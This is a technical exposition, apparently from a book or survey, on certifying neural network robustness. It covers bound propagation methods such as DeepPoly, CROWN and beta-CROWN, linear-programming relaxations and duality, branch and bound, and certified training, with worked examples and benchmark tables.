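Kwiatkowska and Zhang still list bound propagation, with CROWN as an example, separately from abstract interpretation. By 2025 the two lines of work had largely merged. Gagandeep Singh of DeepPoly and Huan Zhang of CROWN both helped write *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, which presents verifiers that have access to a network's weights as abstract interpreters. In their tests of Scepter, Singh and colleagues use Xu and colleagues' auto_LiRPA library as one of the existing implementations of DeepPoly.

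### What the soundness proofs require

To be sound, an abstract transformer must be correct even for vectors that no input produces, but Zhang and colleagues prove only that the two final linear functions enclose the network's output for every input in the region. So l and u only have to bound the neuron's values on those inputs, and the certifier may get these bounds from any sound method.

The difference matters when α is 1 at x5 and x6. The linear bounds then give x7 a lower bound of −2, although box propagation shows that x7 is never negative. CROWN's theorem allows a certifier to use the box bound and treat the ReLU on x7 as active. DeepPoly's original invariant does not allow this, but the variant that includes the concrete bounds in the concretization does.

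A theorem about real numbers doesn't cover rounding errors in the program that computes the bounds. For this reason, Singh and colleagues call Fast-Lin unsound for floating-point arithmetic and design DeepPoly to allow for rounding. Two programs that use the same bounding lines can therefore return slightly different bounds.

### Forward passes and cheaper intermediate bounds

A certifier can also propagate linear bounds from the network's inputs towards its outputs, which Xu and colleagues call forward mode. It stores two linear functions of the inputs for each neuron and uses them to compute those of the next layer. A single pass gives bounds for all neurons, but each function needs a coefficient for every input, which is 784 for an MNIST image and many more for a large photograph. Backward mode starts from the quantity to be bounded, such as a margin, and needs a separate pass for each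 one.

Forward mode is less precise than backward mode because it discards the relations between hidden neurons. With DeepPoly's lines, the upper bound for x11 is 6 in forward mode and 5.5 in backward mode. A certifier that reuses input-level bounds during back-substitution loses the same amount of precision. With Fast-Lin's parallel lines, the upper bounds are also 6 in forward mode and 5.5 in backward mode.

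DeepZ also works forward, but it gets 5.5. It keeps a separate noise symbol for the error at each unstable ReLU, so errors that reach x11 along two paths can partly cancel. Forward mode adds these errors into one constant, so they can't cancel.

Most of the computation in CROWN and DeepPoly is for the hidden layers, because every ReLU needs its own l and u before the final pass can start. Xu and colleagues describe two faster variants, which get these intermediate bounds from boxes or from a forward pass and use backward mode only for the output. On the small network, boxes give [0, 4] for x7 instead of [0, 3], but the final pass still returns [1, 4] for the margin with DeepPoly's lines at the ReLUs.

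The same shortcut makes Fast-Lin worse, even though boxes raise the lower bound on x7 from −1 to 0. The ReLU on x7 now counts as active, so Fast-Lin replaces x9 with x7. From x7 ≥ x1 it gets a margin of at least 0, which is not enough for a proof, whereas the looser line 0.75·x7 had given 0.25. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) reports more generally that tighter lines around an activation can lead to looser bounds on the output. It also points out that for an unstable ReLU every lower slope from 0 to 1 is a tightest choice, meaning that no other valid line is at least as high everywhere.

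Xu and colleagues compared the modes on a normally trained transformer that classifies the sentiment of sentences with 82.0% accuracy. When one word could be replaced by a synonym, boxes verified the class for 0.6% of test sentences, forward mode for 60.6%, and forward mode followed by a backward pass for 65.0%. With up to six words replaced, the last two figures fell to 35.0% and 38.7%, so the backward pass added about four percentage points in each case. On an LSTM, an older type of network for text, boxes again verified 0.6% and the other two methods verified none.

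### From layers to any computation graph

Fast-Lin and CROWN assume a chain of layers, but many networks have branches. In a residual network, for example, a block's input skips several layers and is added to their output. Earlier researchers derived the bounds by hand for each new architecture. Xu and colleagues automated the derivation, as automatic differentiation had done for gradients.

A network can be represented as a directed acyclic graph. Each node is an operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a ReLU, and an edge leads from a node to every node that uses its result. Each kind of operation needs one backward rule, which takes the coefficients of the node's result and returns coefficients for the node's inputs and a constant. For a ReLU this is the sign rule, and for an affine node it is multiplication by the weights.

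The algorithm starts by giving the output node the coefficient 1 and every other node 0. It then applies the backward rules from the output towards the inputs, adding each new contribution to the node's existing coefficients. It processes a node only after all the nodes that use its result and affect the output, so contributions along different paths can partly cancel before the algorithm chooses a line, as those of x6 did in DeepPoly's bound on x11. Once only input nodes have non-zero coefficients, the output has a linear bound in terms of the inputs. Xu and colleagues prove the procedure sound for any such graph. Their proof relies on each rule replacing a term with something that bounds it in the required direction, as in back-substitution.

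The graph also allows other quantities to vary besides the image. Weights can be input nodes, so the same algorithm can bound how much the training loss changes when the weights move within a given distance. A matrix multiplication then has two uncertain factors and needs linear bounds of its own. If x ≥ l_x and y ≥ l_y, the product (x − l_x)(y − l_y) is at least 0, and multiplying it out gives

x·y ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y.

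The output node can be the loss itself instead of the margins. For K classes, a certifier used in training would normally compute K bounds per image and then combine them. With the loss as the output, it computes only one bound, which made it possible to train with such bounds on datasets with 200 and 1,000 classes.

Only the last step depends on the shape of the input region. When up to δ words of a sentence may change to synonyms, the region is a finite set of sentences, too many to list if the sentence is long. The final bound is linear, so each word contributes a separate term. Xu and colleagues find the minimum by dynamic programming over the number of words changed so far. Since the terms don't interact, replacing the words whose best synonyms lower the bound most, up to δ of them, gives the same minimum. Words whose synonyms don't lower the bound stay unchanged.

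### The triangle program and its dual

Salman and colleagues explain that so many methods resemble one another because they all approximate the same optimization problem. That problem is to minimize the margin over the input and all hidden values, subject to the equations of the network and the bounds l and u. Every constraint is linear except the activation equations, which for a ReLU are y = max(0, x). Replacing each of these with the three inequalities of the triangle relaxation gives a linear program. All values that the network can compute from an allowed input still satisfy the new constraints, so the minimum cannot rise and is therefore a sound lower bound on the margin.

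Solving this program exactly requires a general solver, and computing the tightest l and u requires solving two more programs for every hidden neuron. CROWN and DeepPoly solve it greedily instead. They keep one lower and one upper line per neuron and go backwards through the network once, choosing a line by the sign of the current coefficient and never revising the choice. DeepZ, Fast-Lin and the certifier Neurify do the same with parallel lines. With the same l and u, no greedy bound can be tighter than the exact solution, because each line is either a side of the triangle or a looser constraint implied by the sides.

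On the small network, the lines at the unstable ReLUs determine the results:

| Constraints on an unstable ReLU | Method | x7 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two flat lines | hBox | [0, 4] | [1, 5] |
| Two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l) | DeepZ, Fast-Lin | [−1, 3] | [0.25, 4] |
| Lower slope 0 or 1 by area, ties to 1 | CROWN as printed | [−2, 3] | [−1, 4] |
| Lower slope 0 or 1 by area, ties to 0 | DeepPoly | [0, 3] | [1, 4] |
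| All three sides of the triangle | Linear program | [0, 3] | [1, 4] |

The linear program does no better than DeepPoly here. Its upper bound of 3 for x7 is above the true maximum of 2 because the triangles at x5 and x6 are separate constraints. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, they allow both neurons to be 1.5, although each is really 1.

Wong and Kolter arrived at the same backward pass from the dual of this program. In a dual problem, each constraint gets a multiplier, and every permitted choice of multipliers gives a valid lower bound on the original minimum. The one-input network that defeated DeepPoly is small enough to show this. Its margin is h − 0.5·x + 0.5, where h is the output of a ReLU with input x in [−2, 2]. The two lower sides of the triangle are h ≥ 0 and h ≥ x. Give them multipliers p and q, both at least 0, and subtract the multiplied differences from the margin:

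h − 0.5·x + 0.5 − p·h − q·(h − x) = (1 − p − q)·h + (q − 0.5)·x + 0.5.

Wherever the constraints hold, the subtracted terms are not negative, so the result is at most the margin. Choosing p + q = 1 removes h, and the minimum over x is then 0.5 − 2·|q − 0.5|. This is −0.5 for q = 0 and q = 1, and it reaches the true minimum, 0.5, for q = 0.5. Lower slopes of 0, 1 and 0.5 gave the same bounds before. The bounds match because adding p times the first constraint to q times the second gives h ≥ q·x, so the multiplier q is the lower slope α.

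In a deeper network, the multipliers that link neighbouring layers are the back-substitution coefficients with the opposite sign. Salman and colleagues derive a recursion for them that starts from the negated row of the margin, multiplies each positive entry by the slope of the upper line and each negative entry by the slope of the lower line, and then multiplies the result by the transposed weights. With an arbitrary α between 0 and 1 at each neuron, the recursion is Wong and Kolter's algorithm. With α = u/(u − l) it is Fast-Lin, and with the area rule it is CROWN. Weng and colleagues had already noticed that, for one particular choice of dual variables, Wong and Kolter's procedure for bounding layers is the same as theirs, although the two groups justified their choices differently.

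Duality also shows that these methods share a limit. Salman and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the best dual bound equals the exact solution of the relaxed program, so working with the dual can save time but cannot improve on the triangle. Others had proposed taking the dual of the original problem, with the exact activation equations, to get a tighter bound. Salman and colleagues prove that this gives the same value for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and several other activations. They call the limit the convex relaxation barrier. In their tests, much of the gap between the certified bounds and known attacks remained even when they solved the linear program exactly. The barrier applies to methods that relax each activation as a function of its own input alone. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes it with a tighter relaxation that still treats one neuron at a time.

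## When the proof fails: slopes, splitting and joint constraints

When a certifier returns a negative lower bound for a margin, either the network misclassifies some input in the region or the bound is too loose. The quickest check is an attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from an input in the region and repeatedly takes a small step that lowers the margin, returning to the nearest point of the region whenever a step leaves it. If PGD finds an input with a negative margin, the property is false and no certifier can prove it.

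Attacking many images also puts a limit on how many more a better certifier could prove robust. In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran several certifiers and PGD on 1,000 images for each of nine networks. On an MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons, DeepPoly proved 16.0% of the images robust. For another 15.8%, the network misclassified the original image or PGD found a counterexample. The remaining 68.2% were undecided. On a CIFAR-10 residual network, DeepPoly proved 24.1% robust and only 0.7% were undecided, so a better certifier could prove at most seven more images robust.

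### Optimizing the lower slopes

DeepPoly and CROWN set the lower slope α of each unstable ReLU to 0 or 1, although every value in between is also sound. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) treats the slopes as parameters and adjusts them by gradient steps that raise the lower bound. This method later became known as α-CROWN.

For the one-input network that DeepPoly failed to certify, the lower bound on the margin is 0.5 − 2·|α − 0.5|. At α = 0, the gradient is 2, so the optimizer increases α until the bound reaches the margin's true minimum of 0.5 at α = 0.5. If a step takes a slope outside [0, 1], the program moves it back to the nearer end. The program can stop after any number of steps, because any slopes in [0, 1] give a valid bound.

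On the small network, this repairs the failure of CROWN's tie rule, which set every lower slope to 1 and got a bound of −1. Let x5 and x6 share the lower slope α, and let α9 be the lower slope for x9. Then

x9 + 1 ≥ α9·x7 + 1 ≥ α9·α·(x3 + x4) + 1 = 2·α·α9·x1 + 1 ≥ 1 − 2·α·α9.

Lowering either slope raises the bound, and the proof succeeds once the product α·α9 falls below one half.

With fixed l and u, the best slopes give the same bound as the triangle linear program, because the slopes correspond to its dual multipliers. But l and u come from backward passes that also have slopes, so optimizing those slopes can tighten l and u too. A linear program cannot do this, since treating l and u as unknowns would make its constraints nonlinear. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the linear program gave a much tighter bound than propagation with the usual slopes, but optimizing the slopes soon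 gave a tighter bound than the linear program. Rebuilding the linear program with the improved l and u tightened the bound slightly further.

The certifier can therefore solve a linear program to check whether better slopes could be enough. If the bound is still negative when every l and u has also been computed by linear programming, no choice of slopes will complete the proof.

Optimizing every l and u separately requires on the order of L²d² parameters for L layers of d neurons. Wang and colleagues let the neurons in a layer share slopes when computing their l and u, which reduces this to the order of L²d.

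### Constraints that relate several neurons

Optimizing the slopes cannot prove that the small network's true maximum is 2, because even the linear program gives only x7 ≤ 3. Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to solve such programs exactly for MNIST and CIFAR networks, some trained normally and others for robustness. The exact solutions did not significantly narrow the gap between existing fast certifiers and PGD.

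The program allows x5 and x6 to be 1.5 at the same time because it has no constraint on their sum. A certifier can derive one from the upper bounds on x3, x4 and their sum, 2·x1, which are all 2. By the sign check that gave the true range of x7, x5 + x6 always equals one of these three or 0, so

x5 + x6 ≤ 2

is sound, and it gives the exact upper bound for x7.

The certifiers kPoly and PRIMA search for such constraints automatically. They take small groups of ReLUs and bound combinations of their inputs, such as sums and differences. Within each pattern of input signs, every ReLU is linear, and a linear inequality that holds in all the patterns is sound for the whole group. kPoly computes the smallest convex shape containing all the patterns, while PRIMA approximates it to save time. Both add the resulting inequalities to the constraints of the individual neurons. Groups must stay small because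 k ReLUs have up to 2^k sign patterns.

On the MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons, kPoly proved 44.1% of the images robust and took 307 seconds per image on average. PRIMA proved 51.0% in 159 seconds per image, and DeepPoly proved 16.0% in 0.7 seconds per image.

Joint constraints are not the only way to get x7 ≤ 2. The triangle bounds x5 in terms of x3 alone, but a certifier can also use the separate ranges of x1 and x2. Since x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≥ −1,

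x5 = max(0, x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2.

In the same way, x6 ≤ 1 − x2, and adding the two bounds gives x7 ≤ 2. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* uses this kind of single-neuron constraint and reports that its fast propagation algorithm outperformed the strongest possible method based on triangles.

### Splitting unstable neurons

A certifier can also remove the relaxation at a ReLU by considering its active and inactive cases separately. In the small network, splitting x5 and x6 gives the same four sign cases, and the largest upper bound for x7 among them is 2, the exact value. Basic AI2 merges the cases after each ReLU, but here the certifier keeps them separate until the output.

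With n unstable neurons there can be 2^n cases, so certifiers use branch and bound to avoid examining them all. They first bound the margin over the whole region. If the bound is not positive, they split one neuron and bound both cases. They discard every case with a positive bound and split the others again. The property is proved when no cases remain and disproved if the search finds a counterexample. If the certifier runs out of time, the smallest bound among all the cases is still a lower bound for the whole region.

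The order of splitting matters. A common rule, BaBSR, uses a quick formula to estimate how much splitting each neuron would raise the bound, and splits the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered Smart Branching (FSB) takes the best few candidates from BaBSR, computes the actual bounds after each of those splits, and picks the split with the largest improvement.

### When splitting gives a complete method

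It may seem that a certifier must get the right answer once it has split every unstable ReLU, since each case is then linear. This is not true for plain bound propagation, as a network with one input x in [−1, 1] shows. Let its hidden neurons be

h1 = max(0, x − 0.5) and h2 = max(0, x + 0.5),

and let the margin be h2 − h1 + 0.25. The true minimum is 0.25. Suppose the certifier replaces each ReLU with the right linear piece but still minimizes over all x in [−1, 1]:

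| h1 | h2 | Margin in this case | Bound over [−1, 1] | True minimum in this case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Inactive | Active | x + 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Active | Inactive | 0.75 − x | −0.25 | No such input |

Two cases still have negative bounds, and there is nothing left to split. In the second row, the certifier used x = −1, where h2 would be inactive, although that case assumes h2 is active. The last row is impossible because it would require x to be both at least 0.5 and below −0.5. The certifier needs to enforce the split constraints, which are the conditions that define each case.

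Xu and colleagues prove with a similar counterexample that branch and bound with plain bound propagation is incomplete. They also prove that it becomes complete if a linear program checks whether any input satisfies the split constraints of each fully split case. Solving linear programs is slow, so their certifier mostly uses α-CROWN and calls the solver only when the number of open cases exceeds a limit, which was 12,000 in their tests. When the solver settles a case, the certifier also tries the larger case it came from, because settling that one makes all of its subcases unnecessary.

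β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, includes the split constraints in bound propagation itself. Let z be the input of a split ReLU and let β ≥ 0. If the case requires z ≥ 0, the certifier subtracts β·z from the expression it is bounding. If the case requires z < 0, it adds β·z. Neither change can raise the expression for an input that belongs to the case, so every β gives a sound lower bound. In the backward pass, this only changes the coefficient of z by β. One pass therefore has the same asymptotic cost as in CROWN, and β = 0 gives CROWN's bound.

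For the second row of the table, the expression becomes

x + 0.75 − β·(x + 0.5).

With β = 1 the x terms cancel and the bound is 0.25, the true minimum. The last row has two constraints and therefore two multipliers:

0.75 − x − β1·(x − 0.5) + β2·(x + 0.5).

Setting β2 = β1 + 1 removes x and leaves the bound 1.25 + β1. This is already positive at β1 = 0, which is enough to discard the case. It also grows without limit as β1 increases, which proves that no input satisfies the constraints.

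The optimizer adjusts α and β together. With l and u fixed, their best values give the same bound as a linear program that includes the split constraints. Once the certifier has split every unstable ReLU, nothing is left to relax, so this bound is the exact minimum for the case. Since there are finitely many cases, Wang and colleagues prove that β-CROWN with branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks. In practice, the optimizer may stop before it reaches the best multipliers. The bounds are still sound, but they may be too loose to settle a case. Sigmoid and tanh networks need a different argument, because no finite number of splits makes their curves linear.

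### Many quick bounds or a few tight ones

Wang and colleagues compared complete certifiers on three CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 properties per network and a limit of one hour per property. The percentages are the share of properties on which a certifier ran out of time.

| Bounding method and splitting rule | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs, BaBSR | 2,368 s, 36% | 2,871 s, 49% | 2,751 s, 39% |
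| α-CROWN with occasional linear programs, BaBSR | 695 s, 17% | 496 s, 9% | 106 s, 1% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 s, 6% | 118 s, 3% | 6 s, 0% |
| β-CROWN, FSB | 118 s, 3% | 78 s, 2% | 6 s, 0% |

On the Base network, the certifier with linear programs examined about 1,000 cases per property on average, and β-CROWN with FSB examined about 208,000. Many quick bounds were more useful than a few from a solver. Part of this advantage is that bound propagation can process large batches of cases on a graphics processor, which standard linear programming solvers cannot do.

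The second and third rows are a better test of the multipliers, since both certifiers use graphics processors and essentially the same splitting rule. On the Deep network, where both solved at least 99% of the properties, the average number of cases fell from 2,455 to 205. This is consistent with plain bound propagation splitting many cases that split constraints would have settled, although the programs also differ in other ways.

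Branch and bound also did better than joint constraints when Wang and colleagues stopped it early. The next table shows the share of 1,000 images proved robust and the average time per image. The last column is the share of images that the network classified correctly and for which PGD found no adversarial example.

| Network | DeepPoly | kPoly | PRIMA | β-CROWN, FSB | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
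| MNIST, 5 × 100 | 16.0%, 0.7 s | 44.1%, 307 s | 51.0%, 159 s | 69.9%, 102 s | 84.2% |
| MNIST, 8 × 200 | 25.9%, 5.6 s | 50.6%, 464 s | 62.4%, 395 s | 73.5%, 95 s | 91.1% |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 15.8%, 3 s | 34.7%, 477 s | 59.8%, 42 s | 72.7%, 7 s | 73.2% |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 71.1%, 21 s | 73.6%, 40 s | 77.5%, 11 s | 79.3%, 3 s | 80.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | 42.1%, 43 s | 45.9%, 346 s | 48.3%, 176 s | 51.6%, 15 s | 55.0% |
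| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 24.1%, 1 s | 24.5%, 91 s | 24.8%, 1.7 s | 24.8%, 1.6 s | 24.8% |

On ConvSmall for MNIST, β-CROWN left only 5 of the 1,000 images undecided, so nearly all of DeepPoly's gap was due to loose bounds rather than counterexamples that PGD had missed. On the network with eight layers of 200 neurons, 17.6% of the images remain undecided, which could have either cause. The results for fully connected networks overstate what β-CROWN can verify by itself, because an exact solver computed some of the bounds l and u before branch and bound started. The running times are only roughly comparable, because DeepPoly ran on a CPU.

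Semidefinite programming relaxations also constrain products of neuron values. They can be tighter than linear relaxations but take far longer. On an MNIST network trained on attacked images, with epsilon 0.3, the semidefinite certifier SDP-FO proved 43.4% of 200 images robust and needed more than 20 hours per image. β-CROWN proved 70.5% in 21 seconds per image, and DeepPoly proved 1.0%. On one CIFAR-10 network, SDP-FO proved less than DeepPoly, 40.0% against 41.5%. Wang and colleagues note that SDP-FO sometimes has trouble converging.

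### Exact solvers for selected neurons

A certifier can use an exact solver to tighten l and u at selected neurons and leave the rest of the analysis unchanged. The usual tool is mixed integer linear programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. For an unstable ReLU with input x and output y, the program can add a variable a that must be 0 or 1, with the constraints

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l·(1 − a).

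If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y = x. If a = 0, the first and third force y = 0. The encoding is therefore exact. If a could take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints would describe the triangle.

*Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) presents RefineZono, a certifier that combines such programs with DeepZ. In the early layers, it solves the exact program for selected neurons under a time limit, and the solver returns valid bounds even if it runs out of time. In deeper layers, where exact programs become too slow, RefineZono uses linear programs, and it can use DeepZ alone for the last layers. It prioritizes neurons with wide input intervals and large outgoing weights, because errors there are likely to affect the result most.

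In the paper's example, DeepZ finds that the input of one ReLU lies in [−1.5, 1]. The exact solver raises the lower bound to −1, which reduces the area of DeepZ's strip from 1.5 to 1. At the output, DeepZ alone gives at least 1.65 for the first class and at most 3.6 for the second, so the first bound is too low to prove that the first class scores higher. Subtracting the two output formulas before computing bounds also fails, because the margin's lower bound is −0.45. After refinement, the first class scores at least 3.25 and the second at most 3, which proves the property.

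In tests on up to 100 images per network, RefineZono proved more properties than DeepPoly on 6 of 10 networks and the same number on the other 4. The gain was largest on an MNIST network with 610 neurons at epsilon 0.02, where DeepZ proved 31%, DeepPoly 47% and RefineZono 67%. The average time on that network rose from 0.2 seconds with DeepPoly to 194 seconds with RefineZono. On ConvBig at epsilon 0.2, RefineZono proved 80% and took 193 seconds, while DeepZ proved 79% and took 7 seconds.

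Singh and colleagues tested the priority rule by reversing it on a network with nine layers of 200 neurons, and they verified two fewer images. The rule may help, but a difference of two images is weak evidence.

RefineZono can also run as a complete certifier by passing the whole problem to the exact solver when DeepZ fails. On a small MNIST network at epsilon 0.03, it took 28 seconds per image on average. The same kind of solver took 123 seconds when its initial bounds came from boxes and 35 seconds when they came from linear programs. The answers were the same in each case, so better initial bounds can save time without changing the result.

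### Assuming that a counterexample exists

A certifier can also tighten its bounds by using the property it failed to prove. In *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) assume that the margin is at most zero and look for a contradiction. Their certifier, DeepSRGR, uses linear programs to bound the inputs and neuron values that are still possible under this assumption. It then reruns DeepPoly with the tighter bounds and repeats both steps if necessary.

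Their example has inputs x1 and x2 in [−1, 1] and outputs

y1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and y2 = max(0, x1 + x2 + 2.5).

The property is that y2 exceeds y1. The second ReLU is always active. The first has an input in [−2, 2], so DeepPoly uses y1 ≤ 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 1 and gets

y2 − y1 ≥ 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1.5 ≥ −0.5.

A counterexample would therefore have to satisfy 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1.5 ≤ 0. Within the input square, this forces x1 into [−1, 0] and x2 into [−1, −2/3], and x1 − x2 must lie in [−1/3, 1]. With these bounds, the upper line for y1 becomes 0.75·(x1 − x2) + 0.25, and the second run gives

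y2 − y1 ≥ 0.25·x1 + 1.75·x2 + 2.25 ≥ 0.25.

Every counterexample would have a positive margin, which is a contradiction. So none exists, and the property is proved.

On 50 MNIST images and four fully connected networks, DeepSRGR proved between 11 and 21 more properties per network than DeepPoly. On the network with three layers of 100 neurons, the total rose from 14 to 35. The average time per image ranged from 13 minutes to two and a half hours, and the longest run took 17 hours. Most successful refinements needed few rounds. When Yang and colleagues raised the limit from 5 rounds to 20 for the 15 images still unproved on that network, they gained two more proofs, and a limit of 50 added none. Their implementation ignores rounding errors, so its proofs hold only for exact arithmetic.

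Even when refinement fails, the remaining box contains every possible counterexample, so its volume puts an upper limit on the share of inputs that the network can misclassify. In tests on aircraft collision-avoidance networks, this limit was at most half of DeepPoly's in more than 90% of runs, and less than a tenth of DeepPoly's in more than 75%.

Tightening a ReLU's input bounds can make DeepPoly allow points it previously excluded. If a ReLU's input x lies in [−2, 3], DeepPoly bounds its output y from below with the line y = x, which excludes the point (1, 0). If the interval shrinks to [−2, 1], DeepPoly uses the line y = 0 instead, which allows that point. A certifier can avoid this loss of precision by keeping the better of the old and new bounds, or by optimizing the slopes.

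### Splitting the input region

Dividing the input region into smaller boxes also makes neurons stable, but less directly than splitting the neurons. In the small network, splitting the range of x2 at 0 lowers DeepPoly's upper bound for x7 only from 3 to about 2.67. Splitting both inputs at 0 gives four boxes and a bound of 2.5, whereas the four cases of x5 and x6 gave the exact value, 2. Input splitting is also impractical for images whose pixels vary independently, because halving the range of each pixel in an MNIST image would produce 2^784 boxes.

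Splitting the input region works much better when the region has few dimensions. RefineZono proved a property of a collision-avoidance network with five inputs by dividing the region into 6,300 boxes, which took 227 seconds in total. A rotated image has hundreds of pixels, but they all depend on a single angle, so a certifier can split the range of angles.

Singh and colleagues used this approach in the DeepPoly paper to prove a property of one image of the digit 3. Every pixel may first change by up to 0.001, and the image may then rotate by any angle between −45 and 65 degrees. The rotation program finds where each pixel of the rotated image came from and computes a weighted average of nearby original pixels. Running this program with intervals instead of numbers gives lower and upper bounds for every pixel over a range of angles. DeepPoly then analyses the resulting box of images.

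The proof splits the angles at two levels. The 110 degrees form 220 batches of half a degree, and DeepPoly runs once per batch. Within each batch, the interval analysis of the rotation program runs on 300 smaller ranges, and the smallest box containing all 300 results becomes DeepPoly's input region. Singh and colleagues report three failed attempts as well:

| Batches | Ranges per batch | Time for rotation bounds | Time for DeepPoly | Proved |
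|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 s | 1.9 s | No |
| 1 | 10,000 | 22.2 s | 1.8 s | No |
| 220 | 1 | 1.2 s | 5 min 51 s | No |
| 220 | 300 | 2 min 29 s | 5 min 30 s | Yes |

The second attempt computed the pixel bounds quite precisely but still failed because it used a single box for all the rotated images. A box lets each pixel vary independently, so it also contains images that combine pixels from different angles. The third attempt used small enough batches, but for some of them the interval analysis over half a degree was too imprecise. The successful proof needed both levels of splitting and took about eight minutes.

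This proof covers only one image on a network with 610 hidden neurons, so it doesn't show how often the method works. Larger networks would also take longer. DeepPoly needed 50 seconds per run for ConvBig at epsilon 0.1, and at that rate the 220 runs would take about three hours.

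## Which networks these domains can certify

Tightening a proof leaves the network unchanged, but changing the network can make a much larger difference. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of training methods, trained the same convolutional architecture on MNIST in several ways. Two of the networks are almost equally accurate and almost equally hard to attack at epsilon 0.1:

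| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| On images altered by PGD | 99.47% | 98.97% | about 0% |
| On bounds from boxes | 98.87% | 98.27% | 98.26% |

The zero is a rough figure because the branch-and-bound certifier tried only ten images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Proving none of the ten is compatible with a true share of up to about 30%. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) provides firmer evidence. Its PGD-trained MNIST network resisted attacks at epsilon 0.3 on 91.0% of the test images, but the best of five relaxations certified only 11.9%. The same architecture reached 86.8% after training on boxes.

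### Two networks for one function

A certifier works through the individual steps of a network, so its result depends on how the network computes a function as well as on the function itself. Take the function that is 1 for x ≤ 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays 0 after that. Both of these networks compute it:

A(x) = 1 − max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1)

B(x) = max(0, 1 − max(0, x)).

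For x in [−1, 2], the true range is [0, 1]. In A, boxes give [0, 2] for the first ReLU and [0, 1] for the second, so the output interval is [−1, 2]. In B, the inner ReLU lies in [0, 2], the subtraction gives [−1, 1], and the outer ReLU cuts this to [0, 1], which is exact. The two networks have identical outputs, so no attack could distinguish them. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives a similar pair, for which boxes return [0, 1.5] and [0, 1].

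In trained networks, a large part of the difference comes from unstable neurons. Mao and colleagues estimated how many a network has by running 50 randomly perturbed copies of an image through it and counting the ReLUs that switched between active and inactive. At epsilon 0.1, the box-trained MNIST network had about a third as many unstable neurons as one trained with EDAC, a stronger form of adversarial training. Each neuron that becomes stable removes one relaxation from the proof and one possible split from branch and bound.

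### Training on the bounds

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018), in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, introduced DiffAI, which trains a network on the output of an abstract interpreter. Ordinary training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the correct class has a much higher score than the others. DiffAI lowers the same loss for the worst scores that the abstract output allows. If k is the correct class, the loss uses the lower bound l_k for its score and the upper bound u_j for every other class j:

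loss = ln(1 + Σ e^(u_j − l_k)), summed over all j other than k.

The loss increases with every u_j and decreases as l_k increases, so it is at least as large as the ordinary loss of any image in the region. The bounds are computed from the weights using operations such as additions, multiplications and ReLUs, so automatic differentiation can compute the gradient, and the training program adjusts the weights as usual.

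On the small network, boxes give x11 ≥ 1 and x12 ≤ 2, so the loss is ln(1 + e), or about 1.31. A training program that bounds the margin directly gets a lower bound of 1 and a loss of ln(1 + 1/e), or about 0.31. This is the true worst loss in the region, because the margin reaches 1 there.

Training with boxes alone is called interval bound propagation (IBP). For each affine layer, it computes the centres of the intervals with one matrix product and their half-widths with another, which uses the absolute values of the weights. The intervals can become very wide early in training, so training programs start with epsilon at 0 and gradually raise it to the target. They also scale the initial weights so that the intervals don't widen too quickly from layer to layer.

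CROWN-IBP trains with the faster variant of CROWN, which uses boxes to bound the hidden layers. It combines the resulting loss with the box loss and gives the box loss more weight as training proceeds.

Recent training methods also use boxes, but make them smaller than soundness requires. SABR uses PGD to search for a high-loss image and propagates only a small box around it. TAPS uses boxes for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the PGD loss and the box loss. These training losses can be lower than the true worst-case loss, but this doesn't affect the certificates, because a separate, sound certifier checks the finished network.

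### Why looser bounds train better networks

DeepPoly and CROWN prove far more than boxes about an ordinary network. Jovanović and colleagues tested whether they are also better for training, comparing five relaxations on four datasets. They used a fully connected network with five layers (FC) and convolutional networks with three layers, or four for CIFAR-10. They certified each network with the same relaxation they had used to train it. Epsilon was 0.3 for MNIST and FashionMNIST (clothing images) and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers).

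To measure tightness, they certified one normally trained MNIST network at 100 values of epsilon and took the area under the resulting curve. The other columns give the percentage of test images certified after training:

| Relaxation | Tightness | MNIST, FC | MNIST, conv. | Fashion, FC | Fashion, conv. | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.73 | 74.0 | 86.8 | 40.4 | 52.0 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
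| hBox | 1.76 | 57.0 | 83.7 | 39.6 | 47.1 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| CROWN with hidden bounds from boxes | 2.15 | 70.5 | 75.4 | 41.1 | 40.0 | 27.5 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 64.2 | 69.8 | 35.0 | 34.0 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 57.3 | 70.2 | 30.2 | 31.5 | 23.4 | out of memory |

Boxes are the loosest relaxation, yet they give the best result in five of the six columns and are less than a point behind the best in the sixth. Researchers call this the paradox of certified training.

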